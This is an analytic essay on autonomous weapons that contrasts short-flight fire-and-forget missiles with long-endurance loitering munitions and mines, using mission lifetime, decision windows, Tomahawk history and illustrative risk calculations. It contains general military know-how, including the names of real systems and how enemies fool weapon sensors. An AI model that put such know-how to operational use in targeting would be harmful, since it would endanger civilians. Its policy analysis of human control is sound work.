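# Human decisions in short-lived and long-endurance autonomous weapons

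## What do "human in the loop" and "fire and forget" mean?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Many of these weapons are decades old. They include guns and missiles that defend ships against incoming rockets, drones that search for radars, and naval mines that detect submarines by sound. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with such defences in service or in development in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS.

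With all these weapons, a person makes a launch decision by laying the mine, firing the missile or switching the gun to automatic. The weapons differ in how long afterwards they strike, and in whether anyone can make another decision before then. Some strike within seconds of release, others search for hours, and a mine can remain in place for years before it explodes. Governments, officers and lawyers disagree about whether the launch decision is always enough, or whether some cases need a later decision, meaning a human decision after launch to approve, refuse, suspend or end the use of force. People often use the phrases "human in the loop" and "fire and forget" in this debate, and they use both loosely.

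### One engagement, step by step

Military writers describe the use of a weapon as a sequence. Work (2021), a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, calls it the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain, in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses a common military list of steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A slightly different list makes it easier to see where people are involved: search, detect, identify, select, approve, strike, assess.

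A drone that hunts air-defence radars searches by flying a pattern over an area. Its receiver detects a radio emission, and software identifies the emission by matching it against a stored list of radar signals. If three radars are transmitting, one of them is selected as the target. Then a person or a rule in the software determines that the strike goes ahead. The drone dives and its warhead explodes. Because the drone is destroyed in the strike, someone usually has to use another sensor to find out what it hit. The engagement itself, meaning one application of force to one target, runs from selection to the strike.

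Machines do much of the work before a weapon is fired, even for weapons not called autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has no picture of it. The pilot relies on computer-processed radar data, the other aircraft's height and speed, and its answer (or lack of one) to an electronic identification signal.

The designs differ at the approval step. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves that strike. The Mini Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that stays over an area until it finds a target or runs out of endurance), has such a mode. According to Watts and Bode (2023) in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, the radio seeker detects a signal, the drone's camera turns towards the source, and the operator looks at the video and approves or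 refuses the attack. The operator can also break off an attack that has already begun.

With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes by itself unless the person watching it intervenes. The usual example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that an operator normally controls the gun directly and switches it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. Scharre and Horowitz concede that in engagements this short, the supervisor may be unable to prevent the first wrong shot and may only be able to shut the system down before it fires at anything else.

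A fire-and-forget weapon needs no human input after launch, so people make all their decisions beforehand. *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, from the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, describes one. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches a missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the flight, and nobody can call the missile back if the radar is on the roof of a school. This limitation is old, since a slinger could not recall a stone either. Scharre and Horowitz note that the new development is the communications link, which lets people redirect or abort a projectile in flight.

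### Two kinds of fire and forget

A person who launches a "fire and forget" weapon may have chosen a particular target. The AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, refines its own path towards an enemy aircraft, and crews generally cannot recall such missiles after firing them. CNAS (2023) quotes Scharre's comparison with "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". Some missiles lock on to the target before launch. Others fly to a point in space, turn on their seekers there and home on whatever meets their parameters. A pilot who fires one of these has chosen a particular target only if the shot is timed and aimed so that only the intended aircraft is in view when the seeker turns on. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, the first guided munition, worked in a similar way. It ran straight for 400 metres before its hydrophones began to steer it towards propeller noise,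 and submarine crews fired it only at ships they had already found.

Or the person may have chosen only a type of target and an area to search. The Harpy, the Mini Harpy's larger predecessor, flies to a loitering area and searches for radio frequencies that its crew set beforehand. At launch nobody knows which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit one. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, nevertheless advertises it as a "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon", according to Watts and Bode. The same label covers missiles with short flights, which crews use differently. According to *Weapons That Watch and Wait*, in the trade magazine Armada International, crews launch such missiles only where enemy activity is under way, but they may send an autonomous loitering munition to an area where it is only probable and leave the munition to search for hours.

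Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a human chooses the target before activating the weapon or the weapon selects it after activation. This test classifies most weapons clearly, but some are borderline. The American CBU-105 bomb, which Work counts as semi-autonomous, releases 40 small submunitions (skeets) over a group of armoured vehicles that a person has picked out, and each skeet finds its own vehicle within the group. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, which Work counts as autonomous, is harder to classify. Its crew fired it at a particular enemy ship on a known bearing. If the missile did not detect a target by the end of its run, it began to search for anything resembling that ship across the whole area the ship could have reached since launch, which grew with every minute of flight.

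Those are American terms, and the US military draws its line at the choice of target. The definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself, but its operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.
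- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (the supervised systems are a subset of these).

A "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. This distinction separates the two kinds of fire and forget. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view, but a weapon sent to find any radar of a given type is not semi-autonomous.

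The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, equates semi-autonomous with "in the loop", supervised with "on the loop" and fully autonomous with "out of the loop". A fire-and-forget missile counts as "human in the loop" because a pilot who fires at a chosen aircraft approves that strike by launching the missile. "In the loop" therefore does not imply that a human can still abort the strike after launch, which is impossible with a fire-and-forget missile.

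Confusions like this have led some writers to give up on the vocabulary. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the concept helped with simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. Horowitz, whose former office at the Pentagon rewrote the directive in 2023, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" was deliberately left out of it. In his view, the phrase suggests continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided weapons do not have. He prefers to speak of human judgment, exercised by the commander who authorises force and the operator who releases the weapon.

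He is right about the words, but his substitute doesn't account for how long ago the judgment was made. It applies equally to a pilot whose missile arrives half a minute after launch and to a crew that laid a mine a year ago. Both have exercised judgment, but the crew's might be out of date.

### Mission lifetime and decision window

The official American definition does not mention time. Neither does the definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the United Nations forum on these weapons, agreed in 2026. According to Lundgren and Wood, the GGE definition largely follows the American one and adds that the engagement results in loss of life. They object that such definitions are too broad because they cover both missile interceptors and landmines. The US directive, however, excludes mines from its scope. An interceptor may finish its work in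 seconds, while a landmine may outlast the war, so we cannot use a definition that covers both to determine when a launch decision is enough.

Mission lifetime and the decision window are more useful than these terms. Mission lifetime is the time from activation until the weapon strikes, someone recalls it, or it can no longer strike. It determines how old the launch decision can be when the weapon strikes. The decision window, *W*, is the time between detecting a possible target and the last moment at which a strike would still work. It determines how much time there is for a decision after launch. Let *T* be the time needed to send an image to a person, for the person to judge it, and for the answer to come back. Whatever the mission lifetime, a person can approve the strike only if *T* is less than *W*.

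A weapon's endurance and its decision window can differ greatly, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, a weapon hidden beside a road can reach a 200-metre stretch of it, and a truck passes at 20 metres per second. The decision window is the ten seconds the truck is in reach, whether the weapon was placed an hour or a year ago. If the operator takes thirty seconds to answer, the answer comes too late. In the second, a small drone with only half an hour of battery is above a parked truck, and its operator can study the picture for ten minutes and telephone a superior.

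In real weapons, too, flight time does not determine how long a person has to decide. A cruise missile can take several hours to arrive, and if the target is a building, the decision window lasts the whole flight. The Block IV Tomahawk has a link that lets its crew retarget it on the way. The maker of the Mini Harpy, by contrast, says it designed the drone for fast-moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. The window also depends on the sensor. When a radar shuts down, a Harpy homing on its signal breaks off and goes back to loitering because its seeker can no longer detect the target. A drone with a camera could still see the vehicle carrying the radar, so its operator would have longer to decide.

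Armed forces first put people on the loop because they had so little time to respond. In missile defence, Scharre and Horowitz write, there is physically no time for a person to approve each shot and still defend effectively. On a long mission, the problem is instead that the facts behind the launch decision may have changed.

| Weapon | Mission lifetime | When a person decides | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
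| Skeet from a CBU-105 bomb | Seconds from its release over the target | Before the bomb's release, for a group of vehicles | Work |
| Small loitering munitions (Switchblade 300 class) | 15 to 45 minutes | Varies by type: at launch, or again before the strike | Armada International |
| Green Dragon, a small loitering munition | About 90 minutes | During flight; the operator can also call off the attack | Watts and Bode |
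| Harop, a large loitering munition | Up to 9 hours | During flight, from live video | Watts and Bode |
| Harpy, a large loitering munition | Up to 9 hours | At launch, for a type of radar and an area | Watts and Bode |
| CAPTOR, a sea mine that releases a torpedo | Open-ended: it waits on the seabed for a submarine | When the crew lays and activates it | Work |

The Harpy and the Harop come from the same maker and can both fly for nine hours, but a person makes the attack decision at launch for the Harpy and near the end of the flight for the Harop. Endurance alone therefore does not determine the design. The Harop has a camera and a two-way data link, so its operator can see what the camera sees and send commands back. The basic Harpy has only a radio seeker.

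Watts and Bode compiled their catalogue from brochures, press reports and other open sources. They warn that it is indicative and that a feature in a brochure may never have reached the field. They also cite analysts who believe that the Harop can home on radar signals with no human involvement, regardless of what its maker advertises. The column on human decisions therefore records how makers and commentators describe these weapons, which may differ from how crews use them in war.

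A skeet strikes very soon after a person chooses the vehicles, so the scene has had little time to change. Nine hours into a Harpy's flight, the crew that launched it may have gone off shift. A ship's crew may have moved to other postings long before a submarine passes the mine they laid. The software will still carry out the remaining steps, from detection to strike, on instructions that people wrote earlier and elsewhere. This raises the question of who is deciding, if the person who launched the weapon no longer is.

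## Why can a decision at launch be enough for a short flight?

If a weapon strikes within seconds or minutes of launch, the person who launched it also decided on the strike, and there is usually nothing useful left to decide. At launch, that person has a particular target in view, or an area small enough to know what is in it, and judges that hitting it is lawful and worth doing. Very little can change before the weapon arrives, so the judgement still fits the facts when the warhead explodes, and a second look would nearly always confirm it.

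Crews have a practical reason to find a target before launching a short-lived weapon, because it has little time to search for one. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. A pilot who fired one hoping that a radar would turn up would almost certainly waste it. The Harpy flies at 185 kilometres an hour with a range of 500 kilometres, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search. Its sensor and software need not be more advanced than those of a homing missile. A crew can launch it without a target because it has more time to search and can cover a larger area.

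How much can change during a flight depends on the target as well as the flight time. A cruise missile may take hours to reach a building, which will still be there, but the people around it may have changed. Scharre and Horowitz explain that crews cannot see the place just before impact, so they rely on the nature of the target and a general estimate of the danger to civilians there. With the early Tomahawks, an American cruise missile, crews could not have acted on a newer view anyway, because an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1992) pointed out that nobody could recall the missiles in flight. If the target can move, the information behind the launch decision soon becomes inaccurate about the target as well as the bystanders.

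### How fast a launch decision goes out of date

For example, if someone loses sight of a ship travelling at 30 knots, two minutes later it could be anywhere within one nautical mile of where it was last seen, an area of about 3 square nautical miles. After 30 minutes, the radius is 15 nautical miles and the area is about 707 square nautical miles. In general, if the ship's speed is *v* and nobody has seen it for a time *t*, the area is π(*vt*)². The area grows with the square of time, so waiting 15 times as long makes it 225 times as large.

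The area matters because other ships may be in it. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is one other vessel per 500 square nautical miles of sea.

| Time since the last sighting | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Other ships expected in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 3 | Fewer than 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 | 1.4 |
| 90 minutes | 45 | 6,362 | 13 |
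| 3 hours | 90 | 25,447 | 51 |

At two minutes, the officer who fires can be fairly sure that the only ship in the circle is the one in the sighting report, but by 90 minutes the circle contains a dozen unknown ships. The circle is a worst case, since a ship's last known course makes some directions much more likely than others, and a missile doesn't have to search all of it. But the area grows so quickly that even if it were halved, a decision made several hours earlier would not be enough.

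A faster missile gives its target less time to move after launch. CIMSEC's *Smart Missile Tactics and Behaviors* (2024), a working draft from a naval think tank, describes missiles that fly 300 miles in half an hour. Their target moves about 15 miles in that time, which is probably no more than the span a single missile's seeker can search. At a given range, doubling the missile's speed halves the flight time and quarters the area the target could have reached, and a warship barely moves before a hypersonic missile arrives.

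According to the same draft, most of the circle's growth happens before launch, while officers assess the sighting report and assemble enough missiles to attack. This corrects the argument for the launch decision, because the relevant time starts when somebody last saw the target, which may be long before launch. Even a missile with a two-minute flight can therefore arrive on an outdated judgement. The circle also grows more during the flight if the sighting is old. Half an hour in the air adds 707 square nautical miles if the sighting is fresh at launch, but about 3,500 if it is already an hour old.

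### The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

The US Navy's Harpoon anti-ship missile reached only about 70 nautical miles, and Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the Navy in the early 1970s, had pushed for a missile with a much longer range. The result was the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, or TASM, which entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. According to *Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, it carried enough fuel for 450 nautical miles, but its effective range was about 250 because it had to keep fuel in reserve to search for the target. At three-quarters of the speed of sound, it took about half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles.

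The reference entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes how the missile began to weave from side to side some distance before the enemy ship's expected position. A passive receiver picked up enemy radar emissions, and an active radar locked on to a ship. A missile that attacked the first ship it detected could easily hit the wrong member of an enemy group, or a merchant ship with no part in the war. The receiver reduced this risk by checking for the kind of radar that the intended target carried, but this worked only if the target's radar was on.

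No sensor on the launching ship could find and identify a target 250 nautical miles away. The Soviet navy had the same problem with its long-range missiles and used aircraft to spot targets and send corrections in flight, but American submarine doctrine ruled this out. The US Navy instead built a network that combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders, estimated where each ship had gone since it was last reported, and sent the results to the crew by satellite. According to Naval Gazing, information took several hours to get from sensor to crew in the early 1970s, and usually under an hour once the network was running. An hour's delay plus half an hour's flight corresponds to the 90-minute row of the table.

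Officials could see the weakness before production began. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reported in *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981) that the Navy's own evaluation of tests and exercises had found its ability to detect, classify and target ships beyond the horizon "seriously limited". An article from the Naval Submarine League described the political risk of hitting the wrong ship when firing at a poorly identified target 200 miles away.

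Naval Gazing reports a simulation from the 1980s in which 139 missiles were fired. Of these, 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships. The blog gives no specific source for these figures, so they are a rough indication at best. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the original target. Naval Gazing considers it a decent performance for half the missiles to hit some enemy ship, and it is as a measure of damage to a fleet. But the result is poor when judged by whether the missiles hit the ship chosen at launch, because 61 of the 78 that hit anything hit a ship nobody had chosen, and about one in ten hit a neutral ship.

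The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s. Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen, in a 2016 history for the U.S. Naval Institute, write that it did so because the fleet could not then identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and because a fast ship could move a long way while so slow a missile was in the air. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*, cites their account and adds a second reason from a 1995 report by the congressional auditors: the seeker was unsuited to crowded waters where enemies and non-combatants mixed. He thinks both reasons were bad. He argues that even with imperfect targeting the missile would have reached further than the Harpoon, and that in a war with the Soviet Union the Navy would have had to fight in crowded seas such as the Baltic and the Mediterranean anyway.

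Filipoff's reply is about what a navy should accept in a major war. It doesn't solve the identification problem, but it helps explain the timing. After the Cold War, the Navy no longer faced a large enemy fleet that justified the risk of hitting the wrong ship, and it rebuilt the missiles to attack fixed targets on land. The most likely explanation is that targeting never caught up with the missile's range and that, after 1991, the Navy had little reason to tolerate this. None of these writers mentions an accident or an objection in principle to a missile that picks its own target.

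The Navy has since returned to the idea with better communications. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, says a modernisation of the Tomahawk upgrades its communications and supports development of a new anti-ship version. The trade publication Army Recognition's *Operation Epic Fury Highlights U.S. Navy Tomahawk Missile Strikes in Combat Operations* describes the ability to hit moving ships as an addition to a missile that operators can already retarget in flight. If a sighting goes out of date, a crew with a working link can send the missile a newer one, which the crew of the old missile could not do.

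### Why armed forces do without a link

Although a communications link solves many problems, some missiles lack one, partly because enemies can jam links. Horowitz writes that the war between Russia and Ukraine has shown how electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted weapons, and that the US military is preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific in which it could not count on reliable communications. In *Fire and Forget*, the philosopher MacIntosh (2021) adds that a weapon that can receive a recall order by radio can also receive signals from the enemy, who might take it over.

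A link can endanger the launcher too. Many naval air-defence missiles home on radar energy that their own ship bounces off the target, so the ship has to keep its radar on the target until the missile reaches it. If the target drops below the horizon, the ship can't do this and the missile loses its guidance. Filipoff explains that a missile with its own radar can finish the engagement alone. The launcher is then free to turn away or deal with something else. Submarines survive by staying hidden, and Naval Gazing attributes the American submarine rule against in-flight updates to the Navy's emphasis on stealth.

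The operator's workload is another reason. One person cannot usefully watch a dozen missiles in their last seconds, and in a mass attack, confirming one shot delays the next. The Phalanx gun has an automatic mode for this reason. The US Navy makes a similar case for its newer air-defence missiles, which have built-in radars. Filipoff reports that the Navy expects them to do better against a stream of targets because they depend less on the ship's guidance radars.

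These are good reasons to want a weapon that needs no help after launch, but they don't show that the launch decision will still be right when the weapon strikes. In a half-minute flight, so little can change that nobody has to show this, and the military advantage comes with almost no loss of human control. A longer flight means a greater loss of control, and military reasons also begin to favor being able to intervene after launch. CIMSEC's draft describes retargeting as the capability that lets a fleet fire early on incomplete information and correct the missiles later. Without it, commanders have to choose between firing now and waiting to know more.

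### Did ordinary weapons ever have a human in the loop?

American officials and former officials also cite these weapons when they object to "meaningful human control", a phrase favoured by campaigners against autonomous weapons. Officials say the phrase implies continuous oversight, which is also Horowitz's objection to "loop" language. Horowitz reports that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase because many precision-guided missiles do not meet that standard, and unguided shells and bullets are even further from meeting it. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz made a similar complaint about minimum standards proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group. They wrote that those standards, if applied strictly, would ban types of weapon that armies have used since the catapult.

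Horowitz traces part of the confusion over the phrase "human in the loop" to its two possible meanings. Some commander always authorises force for an operation as a whole and sends people or machines to use it, but there may be nobody who can intervene in a single shot. Senior officials who promise a "human in the loop" may mean that a commander authorises the operation, while their listeners think that someone can intervene in each shot. Horowitz thinks the phrase makes some sense for nuclear weapons because they are so destructive, and US policy in 2022 did promise to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to presidential decisions about their use.

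Horowitz illustrates human judgement without a human in the loop by describing an imaginary air-to-air missile that uses AI to recognise its target and that nobody can overrule after launch. A commander has authorised force and a pilot has fired, just as with today's AIM-120, and the only difference is a more capable seeker. This seems right, as long as the pilot fires at an aircraft that is already there. In his next example, a commander sends an uncrewed combat aircraft into an active war zone to find and attack enemy bombers. Horowitz says that the commander exercises human judgement here too and remains accountable for the result.

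The pilot's case and the commander's are less alike than he suggests. The pilot is judging an aircraft that is on the radar now, while the commander is judging a type of aircraft, a place and a period of time, and the autonomous aircraft may act on that judgement long after it was made. We can still hold the commander responsible for an order that has gone out of date, but this doesn't protect whoever the missile hits. The history of bullets and homing missiles shows that people can use force responsibly without continuous oversight when the flight is short. It is weak evidence about weapons that search for hours, because armies have used so few of them.

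Horowitz expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight and a narrower mission, because it could meet many different situations and targets. He finds autonomy easier to accept the "cleaner" the battlefield is. That rule is sensible, but it should also account for time, because an area that was clean at launch can become crowded later.

### Should a human decide at the last moment?

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law, holds the opposite view. According to MacIntosh, O'Connell argues in a 2014 book chapter, *Banning Autonomous Killing*, that people should exercise judgement at every point in a weapon's operation, above all just before it kills, because that is the last chance to reconsider. In her view, anyone who leaves that decision to a machine abdicates moral and legal responsibility for the death. MacIntosh compares this last chance to the final telephone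 call to a state governor, who may still stop an execution.

Taken literally, O'Connell's position would rule out nearly every weapon. Nobody can stop a bullet at the skin and think again, as MacIntosh says, so a rule that required it would forbid guns. But O'Connell's subtitle refers to "near-time" lethal decisions, a looser standard that a pilot who fires thirty seconds before impact might well meet. Read this way, her position is compatible with most short flights but conflicts seriously with the use of a weapon that strikes nine hours after anyone last thought about the target. Whether launching such a weapon legally counts as the "attack" is a separate dispute.

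MacIntosh defends autonomous fire-and-forget weapons in general. He imagines a well-informed and decent person who takes the laws of war into account and chooses the action with the best expected moral result. He separates three questions that people often confuse: whether anyone should reconsider the decision before the weapon kills, whether they should reverse it, and whether a human or a machine should reconsider it. He argues that in many cases such a person should launch the weapon and leave it alone.

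In some of his cases, the person may see most clearly at launch and expect the confusion of battle, or a temptation foreseen and rejected in advance, to worsen their judgement later. In others, reconsidering would defeat the purpose, as with a threat that deters only if the enemy knows that nobody will call it off. He also worries that if each member of a group of drone operators could track and recall their own drone, each might pull back on learning that theirs would be the one to kill, and a necessary strike might never happen. And a machine may be faster or more accurate than a person who interrupts it.

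MacIntosh thinks people should reconsider, and perhaps abort, if they discover after launch that many more people will die than they had thought. If they cannot abort and the weapon is slow, they may even have a duty to warn the target. But he does not accept a change of heart as a good reason to reconsider if the person foresaw and discounted it beforehand. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum would object that people sometimes learn something moral by facing the act, and so come to see any death as worse than they had believed. MacIntosh concedes that this can happen, and that some weapons should be recallable for that reason. But he replies that soldiers often know the horror already, and that they can also learn by studying a strike afterwards. By then, however, it is too late to act on the lesson if it is that they should have called off the strike.

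He replies to those who insist on meaningful human control that we should want moral control. He argues that if we were offered a bad human who would kill an innocent person or a good robot that would kill only the guilty, we would choose the robot. He is right, but the example assumes that the robot gets the answer right, and people doubt that a weapon that has been searching for hours will do so.

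MacIntosh's argument does not depend on the flight being short. He writes that once a person's best guess is that reconsidering would be inappropriate, the difference between a weapon that strikes after seconds and one that strikes after years is "merely one of degree". That is true, but differences of degree can matter. A sensible officer would treat 3 square miles of sea differently from 25,000, although they too differ only in degree.

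Let *p* be the probability that, by the time of the strike, the facts have changed enough to make it wrong. Let *q* be the chance that a person looking again would notice, *H* the harm of a wrong strike, and *c* the combined drawbacks of providing for the second look, including missed targets, hacked links and good strikes called off by mistake. On MacIntosh's own method of weighing expected results, a later decision is worth having when *q* × *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. Most of his cases give reasons to think that *q* is low or *c* is high, but no reason to think that *p* is low. A short flight is itself a reason to think that *p* is low, but *p* can grow on a long mission.

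To cover a long mission, MacIntosh needs further premises. One possible premise is that the launcher can predict the whole period well enough, perhaps because only the enemy could enter the area. His example of a weapon guarding an aircraft carrier relies on this premise, since he assumes that anything overhead is hostile. Another is that the weapon itself can detect the relevant changes and hold its fire, which he hopes for but does not show. And if the launcher can foresee that the strike will become wrong at some point, something has to stop the weapon by then.

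He accepts this last point when he discusses landmines. He writes that the mistake is to lay them with no plan for deactivating them, although everyone can predict that they will have to be removed when the fighting ends, if not before. He suggests mines that decay into something harmless, or mines that people can switch off and collect after the war. Mines that decay need no further decision, because the person who lays them has already set a limit, but somebody has to decide when to switch off the others, perhaps years later.

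## What changes when a weapon waits for days or years?

A weapon that has waited for a month can strike the wrong thing even if it works perfectly and its crew made no mistake at launch, because civilians may have moved back into the area or the fighting may have stopped. The weapon has also detected many more objects than a missile does in half a minute, and it could have misidentified any of them. Its sensors may have deteriorated, the enemy may have learned how to fool it, and the officers who knew why they put it there may have moved to other jobs.

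These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. For instance, a better seeker makes fewer identification errors but can't detect a ceasefire.

### Four things that can go wrong during a wait

The facts behind the launch decision go out of date. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the examples of enemy troops leaving a house, which then stops being a military objective, and civilians moving in next to a target. The weapon may have no sensor that can detect either change. Other changes happen far from the weapon. Two governments may agree on a ceasefire, or a navy may sell a warship to a neutral country, and the ship will sound the same after the sale. In both cases, a strike would be wrong even if the weapon identified its target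 correctly.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) imagines an armed drone that patrols a disputed area during a crisis and can strike without approval. If it attacks an enemy radar, it hits a target that would be legitimate in wartime, but at a time when nobody wanted to start shooting. Scharre argues that sending out such a drone could amount to delegating the decision to begin hostilities.

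A weapon that waits longer also encounters more objects, which adds risk even if nothing in the area changes. Scharre shows this by imagining that the HARM missile and the Harpy both have a faulty seeker that mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM could attack one only if it were in view during the missile's few minutes in the air, whereas the Harpy has hours to come across one.

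The chance of a mistake at each encounter can also rise. Silt may cover a sensor on the seabed. Software may contain a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances, which are more likely to occur during a long mission. Scharre recalls that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. Tests had not revealed that crossing the line would cause this failure.

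A long wait also gives the enemy time to study the weapon. Scharre describes two ways to trick one: feeding its sensors false data and exploiting its predictable behaviour. An enemy who has watched a weapon for a month, or recovered one from the seabed, has a better chance of succeeding with either. A weapon that kept learning after release might adapt to such tricks, but its users would no longer know how it would behave. In a SIPRI exercise where experts assessed imaginary weapons, most of the experts rejected any weapon whose target recognition keeps learning after activation (Bruun 2024, *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

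Finally, the people who understood the order leave their posts. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, point out that the "user" of a weapon is several people, including intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and operators. Each may know something that the others don't, such as why the planners thought the area was empty. Suppose four such people serve two-year tours with unrelated start dates. Each has an even chance of still being in post a year later, so the chance that all four are there is one in sixteen. Their successors may have the written order but not know about the doubts that the four discussed before signing it.

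SIPRI notes that the gap between activating a weapon and its use of force could be "hours, days, weeks, even months". It adds that this gap may make the user feel less responsible, because the link between action and consequence is less clear. Someone who inherits the weapon from a predecessor probably feels even less responsible for it.

### How the risk grows with time

The following two calculations are illustrations with invented numbers. They show how the risk grows with time, not how dangerous any real weapon is.

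Suppose a weapon detects two objects a day that it should not attack, and has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly striking each one. In *t* days it has 2*t* such encounters. The chance that it makes no wrongful strikes is 0.999^(2*t*), which is very close to exp(−0.002*t*), so the chance of at least one is about 1 − exp(−0.002*t*).

The second concerns the launch judgement. Suppose a relevant change, such as a ceasefire or the return of civilians, happens on average once every 60 days. The chance that at least one has happened by day *t* is 1 − exp(−*t*/60).

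| Length of the wait | Chance of at least one wrongful strike | Chance that the launch judgement is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| 9 hours | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 30 days | 5.8% | 39% |
| 2 years | 77% | Almost 100% |

The weapon in the first calculation is right 999 times out of 1,000, however long it waits. That accuracy is good enough for half an hour but very poor for two years. The risk at first grows in proportion to the wait, so there is no particular day when it becomes unacceptable.

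The last column doesn't depend on the quality of the weapon. A perfect seeker would reduce the chance of a wrongful strike in the first calculation to zero, but the launch judgement would go out of date just as fast. The column also matters for the earlier question of whether a second look is worthwhile, because a second look would almost never find a relevant change after half an hour but would find one about four times in ten after a month.

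An outdated judgement does no harm until the weapon finds something to strike, so the risk depends on when a target arrives. The 39 per cent chance applies to the last day of the month, and the chance is lower on earlier days. If a target is equally likely to arrive on any day, the chance that the judgement is out of date by then averages 21 per cent over a 30-day wait and 92 per cent over two years.

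Both formulas assume that events are independent and that their rates stay the same. Neither assumption is reliable, and the results can be too high or too low.

Shared faults are one reason. The 0.1 per cent might mean that one vessel in a thousand makes a sound that the software always mistakes for a target's. If the same twenty fishing boats pass the weapon again and again, the chance that any of them is such a vessel is about 2 per cent, much lower than 77 per cent, however long the weapon waits. But if one of them is, the weapon will strike it on its first visit, and so will every identical weapon along the coast.

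If the enemy adapted by learning to imitate a target's signature, or to lure the weapon into attacking passing ships, the chance of error at each encounter might rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The chance of a wrongful strike within a single month would then be 45 per cent, and tests before launch would not have revealed the problem.

A weapon with a single warhead can make at most one wrongful strike, and a correct strike also ends its wait. If a real target passes every 100 days on average and the weapon always attacks it, the chance of misidentification over two years falls from 77 to about 17 per cent, because the weapon has usually used its warhead already. But if relevant changes come every 60 days on average, a change will come before the target in about 62 per cent of cases. The weapon would then correctly identify and destroy a ship that its owners might no longer want to attack.

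These numbers also show that an accuracy figure means little without a time period. The imaginary weapons in Bruun's exercise had accuracies of 85 to 95 per cent, and many of the experts thought 85 per cent too low in any context. Bruun doesn't say how much of the error comes from missing real targets and how much from attacking the wrong objects. If 85 per cent accuracy meant a 15 per cent chance of attacking each wrong object, a weapon that encountered two such objects a day would have about a 90 per cent chance of making a wrongful strike within a week.

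### How much damage can it do before people regain control?

The risk from an autonomous weapon depends on both the probability of a wrongful strike and the damage that could follow. Scharre measures the second by "damage potential", the damage an autonomous system could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. For a weapon, this depends on the power of its warhead, the kind of target it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how fast it strikes, how far it can travel, and how long people take to intervene.

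He applies the measure to four weapons that could use the same seeker and software: the HARM, the Harpy, and two imaginary drones that carry several missiles and return to base. A faulty HARM can hit one wrong object close to where its crew aimed it. A faulty Harpy can also hit only one, but anywhere in its search area and hours later. If a person has to approve each radar a drone attacks, the drone will probably hit only one wrong object, because the person can refuse the next request. A drone that needs no approval could keep attacking the wrong objects until it ran out of missiles, perhaps over 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles.

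A waiting weapon with one warhead is fairly safe by this measure. But Scharre also wants armed forces to add up the damage potential of all the weapons of one type operating at the same time, since a flaw in one is probably present in the rest. Human soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

A crew using the HARM or the Harpy can stop launching more weapons when it learns of a mistake, but a force that has laid 200 waiting weapons in one night has already deployed them all. If errors are independent, the numbers in the first calculation give an average of about two and a half days until the first wrongful strike, and about twelve such strikes in a month. If people could switch off the remaining weapons immediately after the first wrongful strike, there would be no others. If they took five days, there would be about two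 more. The delay before people intervene therefore matters as much as the weapon's accuracy.

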